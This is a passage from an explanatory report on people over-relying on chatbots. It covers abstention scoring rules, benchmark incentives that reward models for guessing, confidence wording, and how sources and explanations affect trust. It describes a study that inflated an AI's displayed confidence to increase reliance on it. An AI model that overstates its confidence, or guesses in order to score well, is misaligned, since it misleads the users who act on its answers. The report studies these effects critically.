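The customer barely changes their mind when the bookseller contradicts the chatbot, and still thinks there is a 75% chance that the chatbot is right about this book. The reasoning is consistent, but its weakness is the customer's low opinion of the bookseller, which another contradiction from the same person would do little to correct. Seeing the result avoids this problem because the customer doesn't have to believe anybody.

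Real people would probably learn more slowly than this. Based on Jones and colleagues' results, the customer would likely give up on this book, rely somewhat less on the chatbot for the next one, and still follow it fairly often when unsure. An empty shelf is also weaker feedback than an on-screen message giving the right answer, because the customer could decide that somebody had just bought the book or that the staff had put it in the wrong place.

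Which books the customer checks would matter as well. A customer who found three bestsellers on the shelf would have good reason to trust the chatbot about bestsellers, but might then believe it about an out-of-print book too, like the participants who accepted a wrong answer from an adviser with a perfect record. After several wrong answers, the customer might become too distrustful, as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did, and ignore the chatbot on questions it answers well.

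Trust in the bookseller might not rise as much as trust in the chatbot fell. Human advisers in the fourth experiment gained little trust from being right, possibly because they often couldn't explain why they were right, though a bookseller who turns the screen round can explain.

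## Making the chatbot say what it does not know

The bookshop customer might not have argued with the bookseller if the chatbot had said it could not see the shop's stock. Developers can connect the chatbot to the shop's records or get it to say that it lacks the information, though the latter has proved harder than it sounds.

### Choosing an answer

For a question like the customer's, a chatbot should take the earliest of these options that is possible:

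1. Get the fact from a live source, such as the shop's stock system, and give the time of the record.
2. If it has no such source, admit that and name someone who can check.
3. If it has part of the answer, give that part along with how likely it is to be right and why.
4. If it has no useful evidence and nobody to suggest, decline to answer.

A chatbot asked whether a shop has an out-of-print book should name someone who can check before it offers an estimate, because its estimate would only reflect bookshops in general. It might reason that few shops have any given out-of-print book and put the chance at 5%. That could be a sound estimate, but the customer may mistake it for information about this shop, and the clerk can check in a minute.

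A chatbot that knows only part of an answer can also give that part and leave out the rest. For a question about a date, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a bluff such as "September 30" with the less precise "Sometime in autumn", which may be all that the evidence supports.

These are possible replies to the question "Does this shop have the book?" from a chatbot that has no stock data.

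| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Poor | "Yes, the shop should have it. Independent bookshops often carry out-of-print titles, so just ask at the counter." |
| Good | "I can't see this shop's stock, so I don't know. The staff can check the shelf and their records. Give them the author and title, and ask whether they can order a second-hand copy." |
| Good, once the user reports that the clerk found none | "Then I'd go by the clerk's search, because I have no stock data to set against it. If the title might have been misspelled, ask for one more search. Otherwise, try a second-hand dealer or a library." |

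The poor reply sends the customer to the right place, but it has already answered "yes", so if the clerk then says "no", the customer may think the clerk hasn't looked properly. The last reply accepts the clerk's result because the clerk could look, not just because the user objected. A chatbot that dropped every answer when challenged would drop right ones too. If the chatbot had answered "yes" earlier, it should also plainly withdraw that answer.

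Some evidence suggests that telling users when a chatbot lacks data changes what they do. A review by Blanchard and colleagues includes an experiment with an AI-generated persona, an imaginary customer whom product researchers could question. The persona made up an answer to a question that its data could not answer, and the experiment tested the effect of mentioning that no data existed. Blanchard and colleagues count such statements among the cues that have changed behaviour. Developers have to build these statements in, because the review's authors warn that an organisation's chatbot is unlikely to produce them on its own.

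### Why models guess

Models learn some things from text much more reliably than others. Spelling follows common patterns, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, proved a lower limit on how often models get facts like birthdays wrong under simplified conditions. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Other facts, such as whether a particular shop has a particular book today, are usually not in the training text.

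Later training could teach the model to reply "I don't know". In the 2025 paper, however, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, although the question asked for an answer only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore adds 0.05 points on average to a model's score, while admitting ignorance adds nothing, which is also why students guess in exams.

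"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but might still score that reply below a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use test scores to choose training methods and decide which version of a model to release, so a method that makes a model more honest about what it does not know can appear to make it worse.

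This explains why developers have had little reason to train the habit away, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing by commercial chatbots comes from test scores. Human preferences may also contribute. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words such as "certainly" 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. The human judges whose choices the paper examined showed no general preference for certainty and slightly preferred plain text to emphatic text, but they disfavored text that expressed doubt.

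### A scoring rule that rewards abstaining

Kalai and colleagues propose to choose a confidence threshold, t, and score each answer as follows:

- 1 point for a right answer
- minus t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"

An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer when it is more than t confident and otherwise abstain.

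With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.)

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with t = 0.75 | Best choice with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.8 | Abstain |
| 50% | 0.5 | −1 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
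| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | Answer |

Some exams already penalize wrong answers, including entrance tests for Indian engineering colleges and older versions of the American SAT. The proposal's new element is stating the penalty in the question, so that the model can limit its guesses to cases where guessing is harmless. The researchers call this an open rubric.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of scoring matters in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA, without mentioning a penalty. The last two rows of this table show those results with penalties applied.

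| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini under the usual scoring, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. The higher score doesn't reflect greater knowledge, since GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2% when both were instructed always to give their best guess. With a penalty for wrong answers, both score below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them.

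The researchers then tried a simple way to reduce errors in four larger models. Each model answered a question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and could be off by a point due to rounding.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
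| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

With the method, all four models gave fewer right answers, but their wrong answers fell by more. GPT-5 gave seven fewer right answers per 100 questions and about 30 fewer wrong ones. For all four models, the method is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. A developer who looked only at the share of right answers would reject it for all four.

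The four models abstained more often as the stated penalty for a mistake rose, but they were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they answered only once. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the questions were unusually hard, so these error rates don't indicate what a user would see today.

The rule also has a weakness in the bookshop case. If shops have out-of-print books like this one in only 5% of cases, a chatbot with no stock data can answer "no" and be right 95% of the time, well above the 75% threshold. But the customer could think the chatbot had checked this shop's stock, and so not ask anyone else. Under the rule, all wrong answers count as equally bad, and it makes no difference whether somebody nearby could give a better answer. A chatbot therefore also has to make clear where its answer comes from.

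Scores can be part of training as well as testing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which the model gives a confidence, q, with each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. Statisticians call this penalty the Brier score. A model that is right half the time gets an average reward of 0.25 if it reports 50% confidence, but only about 0.05 if it reports 95%.

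A model trained this way scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right, because an answer with a probability p of being right, given with a stated confidence of p, scores p² on average. The model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer certain to be wrong with a confidence of zero, but that answer would score nothing. Even a poor guess scores slightly more than nothing, so the method trains a model to admit that it is guessing rather than to stop guessing. This helps only if users see the stated confidence and take notice of it.

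### What developers have adopted

Developers and testers have only partly adopted penalties for wrong answers. Anthropic's early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold better than the usual one of zero, but not suitable for every question. They suggest stating the scoring rule in the question itself.

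AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, also deducts points for wrong answers. Its hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, out of the questions it fails to answer correctly. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all since superseded. The website treats these rates as shares of all questions and concludes that GPT-5.5 gave 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. That is impossible, because it also lists GPT-5.5 as 57% right, so at most 43% of its answers could be wrong.

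Developers also publish written rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Kalai and colleagues summarise its December 2025 version as "correct answer > no answer > wrong answer" and call this ranking vague. The ranking fits any confidence threshold for answering between 0% and 100%, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot that is 60% sure should answer.

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when it is relevant, and not to express more or less confidence than they have. It accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. The bookshop customer would probably not have endorsed relying on a stock report from a program that could not see the stock. Neither document is evidence of how the companies' chatbots behave.

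OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered. Better models will therefore reduce the need to abstain but won't remove it.

### How people respond to expressions of doubt

A chatbot's admission of doubt reduces over-reliance only if people act on it, and they respond strongly to some phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants chose whether to use a model's answer to a trivia question or look the answer up. They used the model's answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

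Such a strong response leads to mistakes when the wording doesn't match the model's accuracy. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and people follow them at those rates. In the last row, the chatbot expresses certainty about 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and uncertainty about the other 40, of which 13 are right.

| Wording | Right answers followed, out of 70 | Wrong answers followed, out of 30 |
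|---|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" every time | 67 | 29 |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" every time | 3 | 1 |
| Wording that mostly matches accuracy | 55 | 4 |

Hedging every answer prevents 28 mistakes but makes people pass over 64 right answers. Matching the confidence of the wording to the accuracy of the answers prevents 25 mistakes and makes people pass over 12 right answers. People in the trivia experiment could still look up a right answer they had passed over, but a customer who doesn't ask anyone else never gets it.

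The exact wording matters too. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the AI less often and answer correctly more often. The gain in accuracy seemed to come from less over-reliance, though plenty remained. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. This may be because readers can take "it's not clear" to mean that experts disagree, and "I'm not sure" to mean that somebody else might know.

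Marking the doubtful parts of an answer shows people what to check. Spatharioti and colleagues, who found that car shoppers were happier with an AI search tool even when it misled them, ran a second experiment in which coloured highlighting showed the facts in which the model had less confidence. People who saw the highlighting noticed wrong information considerably more often and made better decisions. Blanchard and colleagues list highlighting among the cues that have changed behaviour but are hard to build into everyday products. Highlighting also depends on the model having low confidence in the claims that are wrong, so a generic claim invented with high confidence would stay unmarked.

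*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. The better decisions in the car experiment suggest that the benefit can outweigh this drawback, but to know, a developer would have to count both the wrong answers people accept and the correct ones they reject.

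Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with no indicator, with sources, or with one of several signs of high or low confidence, such as a label or percentage. The researchers assigned these at random, so a wrong answer was as likely to carry a high-confidence label as a right one.

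People who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. A low-confidence label therefore lowered ratings about as much as the answer being wrong did, by only 0.15 points. The label lowered ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so it made people slightly more doubtful but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

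After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. This is only a minor weakness, because people need indicators only while they don't know whether an answer is right. The study also measured opinions, not decisions, so it doesn't show whether someone who still rates an answer 3.6 out of 5 would phone the shop. Participants also had little reason to care about a single screenshot concerning someone else's plant.

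Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight young chatbot users, whose answers suggest why such labels can mislead. Some understood "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had "double-checked" the answer, so there was no need to check it again. For a question about stock, "I can't see the shop's records" is probably safer than "confidence: low", because it is harder to misunderstand and tells the customer what information is missing.

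Steyvers and colleagues found that recognising a doubtful answer doesn't give users a better one, so a reply should also, if possible, name somebody who can check it.

### When overstated confidence helps

It might seem that a chatbot should never sound surer than it is. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found an exception. They asked people to choose between two answers to questions such as which city a photograph showed or whether a comment was sarcastic. Participants marked an answer and their confidence on a scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then change their answer. (The "AI" was in fact the average of earlier participants' answers.)

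The advice was right about 80% of the time, and the researchers told participants so. Participants were right 64–73% of the time before seeing the advice and 74–77% afterwards. They would have been right more often if they had always followed the advice, but in about half the cases they didn't adjust their answer.

The researchers then exaggerated the AI's confidence for some participants, for example by showing 80% instead of 70%. These participants took more notice of the AI, and their accuracy rose by about 2–6% compared with showing its actual confidence, according to *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

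Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, the AI is right 80% of the time and the user 70%, and their mistakes are independent. The AI is right and the user wrong on 24% of questions, while the user is right and the AI wrong on 14%. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right about 63% of the time. If the user gives way in 100 more disagreements, about 63 of the resulting answers will be right, instead of about 37.

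The benefit depends on the AI being right more often than the user when they disagree, and on the user giving its answers too little weight. The situation was similar in Berger and colleagues' datasets, where people often rejected good AI advice. But Shaw and Nave's participants followed nearly 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers, so they were already relying on it too much.

The exaggeration also kept the AI's confidence levels in the same order, so people could still tell more certain advice from less certain advice, unlike with a chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything.

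The bookshop case meets none of these conditions. In the earlier illustrative figures, when a chatbot without stock data answers "yes" and the clerk finds nothing, the shop has the book about six times in 1,000, so a more persuasive chatbot would mislead almost everyone it persuaded.

Even where exaggerating the AI's confidence helps at first, the benefit may not last. Participants in the Stanford experiment never found out which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the AI was overstating its confidence. Warren and colleagues found that trust fell further on average after people saw a high-confidence indicator than after they saw a low-confidence one. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that their own method can mislead users and is unsuitable for practical use. If users give good advice too little weight, a developer could tell them honestly how often the AI has been right on similar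 questions.

### What live stock data can and cannot fix

The best remedy in the customer's case is to let the shopping assistant read the shop's current stock records. Those records provide evidence that depends on whether the shop has the book, which the chatbot in the earlier calculation did not have.

Suppose again that shops have a book like this in 500 of 10,000 requests. A good live connection might report a copy in 90% of the cases where there is one and in 2% of those where there isn't. It would then report 450 copies that exist and 190 that don't, so a "yes" would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 24% for the day-old data in the earlier calculation. For a popular book that is in stock half the time, a "yes" from the live connection would be right about 98% of the time.

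The remaining errors come mostly from the shop. A customer may be holding the last copy, a thief may have taken it, or somebody may have put it on the wrong shelf. A live connection passes on whatever is in the record, so even an up-to-date answer can be wrong. If the clerk searches the shelf and finds nothing, the customer should believe the clerk over the record. If the clerk has only looked at the same record, a disagreement more likely means that one search was for the wrong edition or branch, and the customer can reasonably ask for another look.

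Live data also covers only what the system records. A bookshop's stock list doesn't show whether the shop can order a book. The bookshop customer wanted a book that the shop could not order, so the stock list would not have settled the argument. The assistant would have needed the suppliers' lists too and, for an out-of-print book, perhaps those of second-hand dealers, many of whom may have no connected system.

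The assistant also has to tell the user when a search has failed. If the connection is down or the shop isn't part of the system, the search may return nothing, which is easy to confuse with a record of zero copies. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that adding search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds no clear answer. A good assistant would distinguish the two cases, with replies such as "The shop's record showed no copies at 2:15 this afternoon" and "I couldn't reach the shop's records, so please ring them."

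## Giving sources and explanations

A source lets the user check a chatbot's answer against something other than the chatbot. An explanation gives reasons for the answer, but if the user can't check those reasons either, the explanation may only make the answer more persuasive.

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a shop has a certain out-of-print book. It could add a link to the book's entry on the shop's live stock page, or instead add a paragraph about how the shop specialises in older books, how well the title once sold and how often copies turn up second-hand. If the shop has no copy, the customer will probably find out within seconds of opening the stock page. Reading the paragraph won't reveal the mistake, because everything in it could be true of a shop that doesn't have the book.

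In the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, a good source reduces the time and effort a check takes (C) and can raise the chance that it finds an error (d). An explanation may change neither, but still lower the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong (p). Blanchard and colleagues similarly suggest that explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

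*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects what the model did, whether people find it understandable, and whether it helps them with their task. A paragraph about the shop's speciality could be understandable without reflecting what the model did or helping people with their task.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

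*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a study of 16 people who each used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. One question was whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it.

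The participants then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Sources seemed to help more. Over the two rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board until they learned from the sources that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

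The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 American adults, having registered their plan in advance. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). A fictional AI called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search elsewhere.

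The last column of this table is a projection that assumes people would follow a more accurate chatbot's right and wrong answers at the same rates.

| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | User's score, AI right 50% of the time | User's score, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
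| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When people saw only the answer, they followed more wrong answers than right ones. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a trial run got wrong, so the false answers sounded more plausible.

Explanations made people follow more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding explanations to sources undid most of the reduction in over-reliance, which matters because chatbots with web search usually give both. Explanations can still help if the chatbot is accurate enough. In the projection, sources and explanations together give the best score when the AI is right 90% of the time, because users gain more from accepting the many right answers than they lose by accepting the few wrong ones.

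Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answers themselves. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People still followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference.

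Participants opened a link for only 26% of the answers with links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who left the links closed and 19.5% when there were no links. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain all of the difference.

Users failed to catch 63% of the wrong answers after visiting a source, even though the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A user given a link to a whole page still has to find the relevant line and compare it with the answer.

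### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Earlier research had mostly found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, or even increased it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone who has to read a passage to check the AI's explanation could answer the question themselves with about the same effort.

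In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw an explanation, which was the AI's proposed route to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, drawing the route on the maze made no clear difference to how many wrong suggestions people followed. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance. Following a highlighted line until it hits a wall is much quicker than solving a maze that size.

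Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right, up") helped no more than giving no explanation, because people had to trace it through the maze themselves. In an exploratory study, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors easier to see. The 15 people who saw this version followed none of the wrong suggestions. In another study, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

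These explanations were easier to check than most that chatbots give, because people could compare the route with the maze on the screen, and every wrong route contained a visible error. A paragraph about why a shop probably has a book has neither advantage. The closest equivalent would be the shop's stock list with the line for that title highlighted.

### Evidence beside the answer

A long document can be tiring to check. In a trial published in March 2026, Irons, Cooper and colleagues tested how much of a source to show. They asked 162 people to judge 15 AI answers about three articles on protecting threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, including one that said a study in Scotland took place in Alberta.

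One group could open the whole article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that a search program had ranked closest in wording to the answer. The third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. The estimates in the table follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
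| Average time for a correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy between the three groups were small enough that they could be due to chance. But people given the explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as the others, and made up for it by accepting nearly all the right ones. They also reported more trust in the AI that produced the answers, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people given the whole article and 4.3 among those given the paragraphs.

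For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy. But when an answer combined several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the whole article were more accurate than those with the explanation. They also did better than people with the three paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. People with the paragraphs accepted fewer of the combined answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't contain everything they needed. The researchers had not planned this analysis as a main test, but it suggests that short passages work best when one passage is enough to check the answer.

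The trial's design put explanations at a slight disadvantage. Participants were told that a different AI would check the answer, but the researchers had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes explained that the answer was wrong anyway, but an AI instructed to look for errors might have helped more. The researchers also excluded articles for which people had opened too little of the supporting material, so the results show how people use evidence but not how often they look at it.

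People are more likely to look at evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill might never generate as much energy as went into building it. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window, and all but three people opened at least one. About 64% opened both for every claim.

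The study mainly aimed to test explanations of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. The researchers expected these to reduce over-reliance more than ordinary explanations of the verdict. People used 32% of the wrong verdicts with an uncertainty explanation, 39% with an ordinary one and 36% with neither, but these differences could be due to chance. Some people found the uncertainty explanations confusing. The one for the windmill claim cited a match between the phrases "expended to" and "invested in building", which would not help many readers.

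Both kinds of explanation seem to have replaced some reading of the evidence. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those with one. The study can't show how much the evidence itself reduced over-reliance, because every group had it. Choosing "do more research" also didn't oblige participants to do any. They knew that their job was to evaluate the AI, and a customer in a hurry would probably read less.

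### Arguments without evidence

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (May 2026) tested explanations for answers that people had little means of checking. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged whether a model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam were right. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

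| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Arguments for the answer made people accept many more right answers and slightly more wrong ones. Arguments on both sides raised acceptance of right answers less, but lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The researchers conclude that only two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

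The figures don't support so firm a conclusion. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and people with the full reasoning text judged correctly as often (60.4% of the time) as those with two-sided arguments. Each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

In the paper, one-sided explanations increased the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The paper also states that they increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in its figures, false trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 40.9% for two-sided ones.

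Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanation a developer should choose, because the kind they rated most helpful also had the highest rate of over-reliance. They rated one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for two-sided arguments and 57% for the full reasoning text. Yet a different model had written the one-sided arguments after the AI had answered.

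An argument against the chatbot's answer to the bookshop question might be that few shops have any given out-of-print book and that the chatbot hasn't seen this shop's stock. That could persuade the customer to ask the bookseller, but it wouldn't show whether the shop has the book.

### How sources fail

A source can't help if it doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the citations in research reports written by 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim only 39–77% of the time, depending on the model.

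Models cited sources less reliably when they were allowed to search more. As researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of its citations that supported the claim fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Newer models have replaced both, but a long report with many links may still deserve less confidence than its appearance suggests.

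These figures depend heavily on the method. An AI model judged whether each page supported the claim, and the researchers checked only 50–100 of its judgements by hand. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so they may have judged some sentences against a source that was cited only for later ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark, on which the page supported the claim 78–94% of the time. In both cases, a claim that failed may still be true, but the user couldn't confirm it from that page.

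Some links in chatbot answers do not work because the chatbot invented the address. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found invented addresses even among citations that chatbots had taken from search results. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often a chatbot cited sources did not predict how accurate its answers were.

The mere presence of sources can also raise confidence. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, some participants wrote that they found answers with sources more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers that lacked sources. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. Some of that confidence was justified, because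 people who opened the links sometimes found the right answer. But those links led to good pages, and links to irrelevant pages might make people just as confident without helping them find the error.

People rarely open the sources that AI answers cite. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and 88% of those summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to a page with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

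The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers recorded only the first three sources in each summary and collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April. The summaries may not have caused the drop from 15% to 8%. Google showed them more often for long searches and questions, which people may be more likely to finish without a click anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same figures, apparently from the same data, so it doesn't show whether people's habits have changed since.

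Ouyang and Narechania (2026) found more clicks in a small study of chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, which asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with ChatGPT, which got the most engagement, the students clicked on references only about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

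When few users click on links, a developer can't assume that users have seen the linked pages, though a low click rate is not the same as over-reliance. A company also can't count on correct information elsewhere to excuse a wrong answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though another page on its website had the correct information.

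### A test for designers

A designer can test any answer by asking whether a user who doubts it could find out if it is right using what is on the screen, and how long that would take. This table applies the test to a chatbot's answer that a shop has a certain book. The times are illustrative.

| What comes with the answer | Can a doubter settle it? | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph on why the shop probably has the book | No | – |
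| A link to the shop's home page | Perhaps, by searching the site | 2 minutes |
| A link to the book's entry in the live stock list | Yes, as far as the record is right | 15 seconds |
| The stock entry itself, with its time and a link | Yes, as far as the record is right | 5 seconds |

The program should copy the stock entry directly from the shop's page, because if the model writes out the entry, the user is only checking the chatbot against itself. Warren and colleagues showed people a suitable design in the interviews before their test of confidence labels. Clicking a citation opened a panel with an excerpt from the page and its address. For an answer that combines several facts, the panel would need an excerpt for each, and a link to the whole document in case the excerpts leave something out.

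To test the sources and explanations, the designer can give people a mixture of right and wrong answers, ask them to doubt every one, and record how long they take and how often they judge correctly. Some links should lead to pages that don't support the answer, as real links sometimes do. A second group should use the same screen without being asked to doubt anything. If the first group catches most of the errors and the second doesn't, the evidence is good enough but people aren't looking at it. If both groups miss most of the errors, the designer needs to improve the evidence.

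Sometimes users cannot check an answer against anything on the screen, as when a customer asks a chatbot whether the shop can order a book. The shop's telephone number is then the most useful thing to show beside the answer.

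## Adding warnings and extra steps

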